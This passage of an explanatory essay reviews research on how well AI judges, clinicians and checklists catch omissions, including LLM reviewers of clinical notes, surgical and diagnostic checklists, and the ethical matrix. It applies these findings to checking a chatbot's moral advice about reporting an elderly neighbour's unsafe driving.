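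Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from the models' attention mechanism. As a model writes each word, this mechanism scores the earlier pieces of text for relevance, and the model draws mostly on those that score highest. It can give a high score to an inserted line, but it has nothing to score where a line was removed from the copy.

To test this, the researchers put the words "missing line" in place of each line they had removed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 67 to 83, and two weaker models gained 17 and 22 points. These gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the markers also show where to look and how many lines to find. Reviewers of advice couldn't use such markers, because they would need to know what is missing to place them.

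Newer models may well do much better on this test, and a model that can run code could compare the two files. But every item includes the complete original, and Fu and colleagues point out that even a perfect score would not show that a model can notice missing evidence or a missing step in an argument.

### Checking a note against a conversation

Fox and colleagues set a harder task, in which the reviewer has a source to check against but no complete version. AI scribes turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note, and a second model, the judge, often checks the note against the transcript and flags problems. The researchers built 495 pairs of notes to test such judges. In 293 pairs, one note lacked a fact that the other contained, such as an allergy to an antibiotic. In the remaining 202, one note had something added or altered.

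The eight designs tested for the judge combined three choices. The judge checked either only that the transcript supported the note or also that nothing important was missing. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note either once or eight times with the results combined.

The first measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below the same note without the flaw, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5. The eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. By contrast, the doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages seemed to catch both kinds of flaw about equally often.

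In practice, a judge has only one note, with no matching version to compare it with, and none of the eight designs was usable under that condition. The design with the highest detection rate flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. A Google model did better, flagging about 20% of the notes with an omission and 2% of the complete ones, though it too was much better at detecting additions and alterations than omissions.

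Combining eight judgements helped slightly. An automated search that kept rewriting the judge's instructions found versions that seemed better, but the gains disappeared on new notes. Another judge, already in commercial use, had an instruction that omissions are not errors. Deleting it made no improvement, but adding an explicit instruction to report important omissions raised detection from 13% to 26% without raising the false-alarm rate of 12%. So someone who wants a model to look for omissions should tell it to, although this judge still missed about three-quarters of them.

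### Listing first, then checking

The remedy that worked best was to replace the open question "Is anything missing?" with many closed ones. The full procedure has four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the facts that the note should contain. There are about 39 per consultation.
2. A model removes facts that are duplicated or unsupported, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
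3. The judge checks whether each fact is in the note, and a model takes a second look at those that seem absent.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This is the auditor's tracing, done by software.

The automated search also produced a single-prompt version, which tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. It worked badly at first because the judge had no room to reason before answering. Once the judge had more room, the same prompt detected more omissions than the four-step version did, at about a tenth of the cost per note. However, it returns only a score, whereas the four-step version identifies the missing fact.

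| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge giving a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Ordinary judge answering yes or no, eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Four-step list and check | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| Crude list of about 62 facts | 99.0% | 98.7% |

If 20 notes in 100 have an omission, the four-step procedure would, at these rates, flag about 5 of the 20 and 2 of the 80 complete notes. Most of its flags would be right, so they are worth acting on. But it would pass about 93 notes, of which 15 have an omission. A note that passes would still have a 16% chance of being incomplete, compared with 20% before the check. With the single prompt, the chance would be about 14%, so a pass from either reviewer is only slightly reassuring.

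The last row of the table shows what happens when the list is too inclusive. The crude method listed everything it found in the transcript and flagged any note that left something out, which included almost every good note. Grading the facts by importance avoids this problem. When Fox and colleagues let the four-step procedure flag missing supporting facts as well as critical ones, its detection rate rose to 59%, but its false-alarm rate also rose, to 36%.

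The judge also has to give a separate verdict on each fact. An ordinary judge's success at telling twins apart was 0.57. This rose to 0.63 when the judge had the list but still gave one overall score. With a separate verdict on each fact, it was 0.79. Giving the ordinary judge more room to reason, but no list, raised its success to 0.67.

Averaging the verdicts loses much of this gain. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The difference is small because one missing fact in 38 barely changes an average. An overall completeness score for moral advice would have the same weakness. An answer that covers 24 of 25 considerations would score 96%, even if the missing one is that the neighbour's disabled wife depends on the car.

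### How far to trust the figures

The lead author's company, Composo, sells tools for evaluating AI and designed the four-step procedure. The test may also favour the procedure, because Fox and colleagues built their notes in much the same way, by listing the facts in each transcript. They reply that the crude method, with instructions written separately, was about as good at telling twins apart. A doctor reviewed ten notes on which the procedure and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and sided with the procedure every time, but the doctor was an author of the paper. The researchers also settled on the flagging rules after seeing some of the results. They have published the test and the prompts so others can check.

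The error rates changed greatly on real notes. Among 261 notes from commercial scribes, the four-step procedure flagged 52% of those with a confirmed omission and 22% of those with no known fault. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions the earlier audit missed. Either way, the 2.7% and 6.2% rates can't be assumed to hold for moral advice.

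List and check can also miss false statements, because a note can contain every fact on the list and still include an invented diagnosis. The four-step procedure was worse than any of the ordinary judges at telling such notes from matching notes without the invented diagnosis. A user who wants to catch both omissions and false statements should ask for two separate checks.

### When the fact survives elsewhere

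Clinical notes often state a fact twice, for instance in the examination findings and again in the reasoning about the diagnosis. When the researchers removed the main statement and left the other, the four-step procedure caught none of 57 cases and the single prompt caught 4. The judge finds the fact under another heading and so doesn't flag the omission.

Fox and colleagues count a fact as omitted when it is no longer where the note is supposed to record it, even if it appears elsewhere in the note, because a doctor would have to read the whole note to find it. This harm is modest, and they agree that these omissions lose the least information.

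This problem is more serious in moral advice. Suppose the chatbot recommends reporting the neighbour and adds, "Be considerate of his wife when you explain what you have done." A reviewing model that checks whether the answer mentions the wife will find that it does, even though the answer never considers how she will get to the hospital. The model therefore has to check whether the recommendation takes account of her dependence on the car, which requires more judgement than finding a mention of her.

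### Reviewing a list with no source

A reviewer of clinical notes can use the transcript to find what a note omits. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers that had to think of the missing items themselves. The reviewers checked answer keys meant to list every English word that could express a given meaning. Each of the 240 keys came in three versions: complete, with two wrong words added, and with two right words removed. Reviewers could propose removing or adding words.

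| Reviewer | Planted extras caught | Planted omissions caught | Unsupported additions per complete key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model found more omissions, but it also proposed about five times as many unsupported words for keys that were already complete. Some of those words may have been right, because the dictionary database behind the keys lacks some synonyms.

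A second test removed that doubt. The reviewer saw 15 words, a simple rule such as "contains a double letter", and a list meant to contain every word that fitted the rule. It then checked the list for words wrongly included (extras) or left out (omissions). GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, caught 94% of the extras and 64% of the omissions, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the complete lists. After subtracting false alarms of each kind, Chen and colleagues found that the model had a clear ability to detect extras but no reliable ability to detect omissions.

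Reasoning may help when there is a rule to apply. When GPT-5.1 had to write such a list itself, its F1 score rose from 67 without reasoning to 98 with it, presumably because it could check the words one at a time. Moral advice has no comparable rule for identifying who matters to a decision.

### Why a reviewer can check only what it can name

Chen and colleagues also argue that the difficulty doesn't depend on how clever the reviewer is. Suppose a reviewer can tell infallibly whether anyone she names matters to the decision about the neighbour. She can strike everyone irrelevant from the chatbot's answer, but to discover that the wife is missing, she first has to think of a wife. If she doesn't, her checks give the same results whether or not he has one, so she can't tell the complete answer from the incomplete one.

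The argument applies to people as much as to models. Either can find omissions, but a reviewer who finds none has not shown that there are none. Knowing how many items to expect would help. If the user knew that three people relied on the car and the answer discussed only two, she could tell that someone was missing without knowing who. But no one can say in advance how many considerations a moral question has.

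Repeated review can make a text more one-sided, because each round removes unneeded material that a reviewer can point to but fixes few omissions. A user who asks several models in turn to criticise and tighten an answer may end up with one that has fewer mistakes but still leaves out the same considerations.

Asking the same model again doesn't solve the problem either. In another of the experiments, ten attempts by one model together produced at most 55% of the acceptable answers. When the model then filtered its own suggestions, the final lists were no better overall than those from a single attempt.

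### What carries over to moral advice

The clinical procedure carries over best when the user's message contains the fact that the chatbot ignored, because a second model can then use the message in place of the transcript. Suppose the user wrote that she had seen the neighbour lift his wife's wheelchair into the car. The second model could read only her message, list the people affected, and then check whether the chatbot's answer deals with each of them.

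If the message doesn't mention the wife, the reviewing model has to think of her using general knowledge. Models may be able to do this, since they can list most of the moral considerations that philosophers list when asked. They also check responses against such a list reasonably well. MoReBench's AI judge applied the philosophers' criteria about as reliably as another expert did. But nobody seems to have combined the two steps, tested them on moral advice and measured both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

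Grading the list by importance may be the hardest part. When two leading models graded the clinical details without written guidance, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A written guide raised it to 0.66. Even so, the doctor who co-wrote the paper rated only one of a sample of ten flagged facts as critical at first, and six after seeing the system's reasons.

Reviewing moral advice would also require a grading guide, and people would disagree about what to put in it. A reviewing model that grades the suffering of a mouse on a glue trap as peripheral will pass an answer that ignores the mouse, and the user will see only that the answer passed. It would be better to show her every omission the model found, along with its grade, so that she can disagree with the grading.

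A second copy of the chatbot that wrote the advice may well overlook the same people, so a model from another company is probably a better choice for writing the list.

No model will have information about the user's promise to speak to the neighbour first unless she mentions it, but a reviewing model could have a third verdict, "ask the user", besides "present" and "absent". It could then output the question "Have you promised him anything?", which requires only the general information that promises can matter. A list of the kinds of things that can matter might therefore help a reviewer to name what it would otherwise miss, but Chen and colleagues did not test reviewers with one.

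## Checklists in surgery, diagnosis and ethics

Like the list-and-check procedure for clinical notes, a checklist replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with closed questions about named items. A reviewer can answer "Does the advice consider anyone who depends on the neighbour?" just by thinking about who is in his household and looking for those people in the advice. If they aren't there, she leaves the box unticked, which is easier to notice than an omission in the text.

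Checklist items can be specific or general. "Has the patient had antibiotics in the last hour?" takes almost no thought to answer but covers only antibiotics. A question about dependants applies to many more situations, but the reviewer has to work out who they are. Surgical checklists consist mostly of specific items and ethical ones mostly of general items, so the success of checklists in surgery is only weak evidence that one would improve moral advice.

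### Nineteen items in the operating theatre

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Surgical teams went through its 19 items aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the room. For example, they checked the patient's identity, whether everyone knew about any allergies, and whether the needle and sponge counts were complete. Some items allowed the answer "not applicable" or "not indicated", so a step the patient didn't need would not cause a false alarm.

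In a 2009 study of surgical checklists, deaths in hospital roughly halved and complications fell by about a third. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined adoption across a whole province, which had begun requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. It compared the three months before each hospital adopted one with the three months after, and found no significant change in deaths or complications.

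| | Patients or operations | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | 7,688 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| 101 Ontario hospitals | 215,711 | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That range includes a modest benefit, but not one as large as in the eight hospitals.

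Part of the improvement in the eight hospitals probably came from catching omissions. Among patients who needed antibiotics, the share who received them at the right time rose from 56% to 83%. At one hospital it rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. But at another hospital, 94% of patients were already receiving all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked. That figure didn't change, yet the hospital's complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Unless this was chance, something besides those six steps must have helped.

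Haynes and colleagues suggest that the checklist also made teams pause, introduce themselves and talk through the operation. Staff may have worked more carefully because they knew about the study, although complications fell whether or not an observer was in the room.

One explanation for the Ontario result is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after the first few months. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, doubts that compliance was that high. He told Newsday that hospitals need to adapt the checklist themselves, because doing so builds teamwork. Urbach and colleagues also describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell sharply for those patients but not for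 the rest. However, teams may be more likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when the patient is already in more danger.

The other explanation is that the checklist does less than the first study suggested. Neither study had a control group. The eight hospitals had each agreed to have a local investigator lead the project, and most other studies with large effects combined the checklist with team training or a wider safety programme. Ontario hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that waited until public reporting was about to begin, though they should have if reluctant hospitals had weakened the result. Ontario's patients were at lower risk on average, since about 60% of them had day surgery, but the checklist made no clear difference to deaths among emergency patients either.

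These results apply only partly to moral advice. Surgeons already know that antibiotics matter, so a reminder is enough, whereas someone asking about her neighbour's driving may never have considered his wife. If much of the benefit came from colleagues talking to one another, a user who goes through a checklist alone will miss that benefit and might do better to work through the list with a friend.

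### When the right answer is not on the list

Diagnosis is closer to moral advice than surgery is, because the possibilities that matter differ from case to case and no list can include them all. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when a checklist leaves out the correct diagnosis. They gave 90 medical students in Berlin six simulated patients who were short of breath. The students could order up to 30 tests for each patient before making a diagnosis.

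One group of students only gave a diagnosis. Another also listed and ranked every diagnosis they considered. The rest did the same using a checklist of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the right one for only three of the six patients. The researchers had warned these students that the right diagnosis might be missing.

| Help the students had | Right diagnosis among those they wrote down | Final diagnosis right | Confidence (10 to 100) |
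|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 59 |
| Writing their own list | 69% | 53% | 65 |
| Own list, plus a checklist with the right diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 73 |
| Own list, plus a checklist without it | 66% | 43% | 68 |

The checklist made students much more accurate when it included the correct diagnosis. When it didn't, they did slightly worse than students with no help, though that difference could be due to chance. Both versions raised students' confidence by about 10 points after adjustment for case difficulty, so an incomplete checklist made them more confident without making them more accurate.

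The same could happen to a reviewer whose checklist has the same gap as the answer. Suppose the user checks the chatbot's advice against a list that covers the driver, other road users and the law. The answer passes, and she becomes more confident in advice that still leaves out the wife. The checklist has done some harm here, because without it she might have kept questioning the advice.

Students given the incomplete checklist still wrote down the right diagnosis 66% of the time, almost as often as students who had no checklist. But they had test results that could point them to it, whereas a user who rereads a chatbot's answer learns nothing new about her neighbour.

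These results suggest that a checklist for moral advice needn't be complete to be useful. If a diagnostic checklist contains the right diagnosis in a share *p* of cases, the expected accuracy at these rates is 0.75*p* + 0.43(1 − *p*). This is higher than the 49% for students with no help when *p* is above about 19%, and higher than the 53% for those who wrote their own list when *p* is above about 31%. These thresholds are rough because only 29 students used the checklists, and they don't account for the harm of misplaced confidence.

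The table also shows that people don't always act on what they think of. Students who wrote their own lists included the right diagnosis 69% of the time but chose it only 53%. A user could likewise write "his wife?" and then report him without doing anything about her transport.

Other studies of diagnostic checklists have had mixed results. The review *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* covers four, of which two found that checklists made diagnosis more accurate and one found no difference from usual care. *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of postgraduate trainees, found no significant effect. In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, therapists who used checklists for mental disorders were more accurate overall, were more confident, and made fewer diagnoses where there was no disorder, but they also missed more real disorders. That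 pattern is bad for someone looking for omissions, because misses matter more in that task than false alarms.

### The ethical matrix

Ethicists have also designed checklists. The Food Ethics Council's *The Ethical Matrix, a framework for ethical debates* describes a grid that Ben Mepham of the University of Nottingham designed to help people make decisions about new technologies, particularly in food and farming. The rows are the groups with an interest in the decision, and the columns are three principles, which a guide from the Food Ethics Council (2019) lists as respect for wellbeing, autonomy and justice (or fairness). The user writes in each cell how the proposal would affect that group under that principle.

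For the proposal "Report the neighbour to the licensing authority now", a completed matrix might look like this:

| | Wellbeing | Autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour | He may become isolated | He no longer decides when to stop driving | The user promised to speak to him first |
| Other road users | They face less danger | They never agreed to the risk | They stop bearing the risk of his driving |
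| The user | She worries less but may fall out with him | She can't easily take the report back | She alone takes the blame for a problem the whole street knows about |
| People who depend on the neighbour | His disabled wife loses her transport | She needs other people's help to go out | She pays for driving that isn't hers |

This version includes the wife only because it has a row for dependants. The method doesn't supply the rows, so someone has to choose them. If the user took them from the chatbot's answer, she would list the neighbour and other road users, perhaps add herself, and fill every cell without thinking of the wife. The finished grid would look thorough but have the same gap as the answer. A fixed row for "people who depend on anyone listed above" would make this omission less likely.

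*Ethical Matrix*, a template by Product on Purpose, has a similar safeguard. Its quality checks require rows for parties without a voice, whether animals, future people or absent people. Under that rule, a matrix for the question about glue traps would also have included a row for the mice.

The promise is harder to catch because none of the three columns is about promises. It appears in the matrix only because the user knows about it. The word "fairness" might remind her of it, or she might write only that the neighbour deserves a hearing. A fourth column for promises and other commitments would help, as long as the user filled it in herself.

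The voluntary driving assessment does not appear in the matrix, which covers only one proposal at a time. Product on Purpose explicitly rules out using it to score a set of options. The user could fill in a second matrix for the assessment, but she would have to think of the assessment first. At most, seeing what the neighbour and his wife would lose if he were reported may lead her to look for a way to avoid those losses.

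In *Technology assessment and the 'ethical matrix'*, Schroeder and Palmer argue that the matrix is helpful for finding facts but much less so for weighing the problems it uncovers. This matters less to a reviewer looking for omissions, because most of her task is to find them. But she still has to decide how much the wife's transport matters compared with a child's safety, which the matrix doesn't determine. Schroeder and Palmer also recommend adding future generations to the stakeholders, which suggests that even experienced users of the matrix had been leaving them out.

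These guides and arguments explain how to use the matrix, but they don't measure how many otherwise overlooked stakeholders it helps people find. Interoperable Europe's *Ethical Matrix* (2023) recommends filling one in as a half-hour exercise for eight to ten people from different disciplines. A group like that may well think of more stakeholders than one person would, in which case the matrix would not account for all of the additional ones.

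### Checklists for people who build AI

*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes a fairness checklist developed with 48 people who worked on AI systems at 12 technology companies. Many worried that they were overlooking some kind of harm and did not know what to ask. Often, a problem was raised only if someone happened to notice it and was willing to seem a nuisance. Participants hoped a checklist would make asking about harms a normal part of the job.

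Madaio et al.'s *AI Fairness Checklist* has teams name the people who will use a system and those it will affect directly or indirectly. After launch, teams are supposed to watch for "unanticipated stakeholder groups", which allows for gaps in their first list. They also consider whether any group would prefer that the system didn't exist and what that group would want instead, which could reveal missing options. In the neighbour case, the equivalent question is what he would prefer to being reported. He might say he wants a chance to prove he can still drive, which leads almost directly to the assessment.

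Madaio and colleagues studied what developers wanted from a checklist. They did not test whether it helped developers find more of the people at risk. Most participants expected to have trouble getting the views of the people affected because they lacked the time, money or methods. This is unfortunate, since those people are the most likely to mention someone the team hasn't thought of. Madaio, Chen and colleagues later added in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that general-purpose checklists can lack the detail a particular team needs. This problem would be worse for a checklist meant for every moral question.

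### What applicants miss and panels find

People can miss ethical issues even when a checklist names the categories. Applicants for European Union research grants fill in a checklist with categories such as personal data, animals, and the environment, health and safety. Ethics experts then review the proposals most likely to receive money. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) compared the issues each group identified in 4,936 proposals that the experts had approved only on certain conditions. Applicants identified about 8,000 issues and the experts about 18,300, so the applicants missed at least 56% of the issues the experts found.

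The true gap is probably smaller. The sample left out proposals that the experts had cleared without conditions, and some of the experts' extra issues may have been false alarms. Applicants also had a reason to leave boxes blank, because declaring an issue meant writing an extra annex. Still, people evidently don't always recognise their own case in a general item such as "environment, health and safety". A user might read "anyone who depends on the people affected" and answer "no" because she thinks only of children as dependants.

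Without named categories, people may stay even closer to what they know. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes an experiment by Owen and Goldberg in which British nanoscientists had to submit a register of their project's risks. Most listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society.

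Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review combines written questions with a panel. AI researchers must complete it before they receive money from one of the university's main AI funds. They write a statement of the risks to society, and academics from fields such as medicine, philosophy and sociology respond to it. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year, when the panel reviewed 41 proposals and went back to the researchers at least once about all the large ones and 29% of the small ones. Its feedback could include risks the researchers had not raised. In a survey, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced their project's design.

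This suggests that outsiders can find what an author left out, and harm to minority groups was among the issues the panel raised most. But these figures don't show how often the panel raised something new rather than asking for a better response to a risk the researchers had already named. The panel also raised issues other than overlooked people, including military or malicious uses and unrepresentative data.

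The researchers wanted more structure, and the form now includes questions such as whose interests are excluded. Stanford HAI (2024), which runs the fund, describes a team building a tool to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. After reading the sample risks on the form, the team realised that someone could use the tool to develop poisons. After more than 160 proposals, the panel was still flagging the exclusion of affected communities in 26% of projects. It is hard to tell how much the new questions help without comparing statements written before and after the change.

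A user has no panel, but a friend she asks can serve the same purpose, especially one whose life is different from hers. Someone who cares for a disabled parent would probably ask about the car much sooner than someone who doesn't.

### Your own list first or a fixed list afterwards

A user can write her own list before she reads the chatbot's answer, or read the answer and then check it against a fixed list. If she writes her own list first, the answer can't influence it, so it won't necessarily have the same omissions. It can also include details that no general list would contain, such as what she said to her neighbour last spring.

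In the Berlin experiment, writing their own lists raised students' accuracy only from 49% to 53%, a difference that could be due to chance, so this method may not help much. Kämmer and colleagues note that the students wrote about four diagnoses each, roughly as many as people consider without being told to make a list. The instruction may not have made them think of more. A user should probably also remind herself that people usually miss half, the warning that worked on the internship students.

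A fixed list helps because recognising something is easier than recalling it. It also seems to help after someone has reached a conclusion. Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, cite earlier studies in which clinicians made fewer errors when they checked a completed diagnosis against a checklist. This held for both heart tracings and physical examinations, and at every level of expertise. The weakness of a fixed list is that whoever wrote it knew nothing about the people in a particular case.

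| Omission | Own list before reading | Fixed list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The wife | Found if the user thinks beyond the driver and the road | Found if an item covers dependants |
| The promise | Found if she remembers it | Found if an item about promises jogs her memory |
| The assessment | Found only if she has heard of it | An item about alternatives may send her looking |

Since the two methods fail for different reasons, it makes sense to use both. The user should write her own list first, because a ready-made one might limit what she thinks of, as the sample aims seem to have done in Bond and colleagues' experiment. After reading the answer, she could then go through a few fixed questions:

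1. Who depends on the people this decision affects?
2. Who will feel the effects but can't speak up, including animals and future people?
3. What have you promised, and to whom?
4. What could you do before this, or instead of it?
5. Who would know about options you haven't heard of?

These questions should catch the three omissions in the neighbour case, because that case suggested most of the questions. But someone who asks whether to report a colleague for falsifying his expenses could answer all five without considering that she may have misread the receipts. Adding a question about whether the facts are right would fix that, but other cases would expose other gaps.

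### Box-ticking, false assurance and length

People who must fill in a form often learn to do it without thinking. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers. Madaio and colleagues report that airline pilots skipped or merged checklist items that seemed redundant, and so missed critical actions. One participant in their study recalled colleagues who had completed a security checklist and wrongly assumed that their product was secure.

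Better wording can make a checklist harder to complete without thinking. Anyone can tick "I have considered all stakeholders", but "Who depends on him?" requires a name or at least a deliberate "nobody". Motives also matter, because a grant applicant who wants money or a hospital that wants a good compliance figure has a reason to cheat. A user who checks advice for her own sake gains nothing by cheating, unless she has already decided to report her neighbour, for example, and wants a clear conscience.

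False assurance is harder to deal with. The *AI Fairness Checklist* carries a warning that completing it won't guarantee fairness, but the Berlin students had a similar warning about their checklist and became more confident anyway. Ending with a question such as "Who isn't on this list?" might help a little, but that is the open question the checklist was supposed to replace. It may be better to report only what was checked. "I checked for dependants, promises and alternatives" leaves more room for doubt than "I checked that it was complete".

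Finally, checklists could make moral advice tediously long. The matrix above has twelve cells for a fairly simple question, and few people would read a chatbot's answer that covered them all. But the checklist is for the reviewer. The answer needs to include only what could change the advice or how the user carries it out, which in the neighbour case adds about three sentences.

The checklist should be short too. A release from the Harvard School of Public Health on the 2009 surgical study describes the ideal checklist as short, extremely simple and carefully tested in practice. The 17 diagnoses in the Berlin experiment added 53 to 81 seconds per patient. Even several minutes would be worth spending before a report that could take away a man's licence and his wife's only transport, but hardly worth it for someone asking how to split a restaurant bill.
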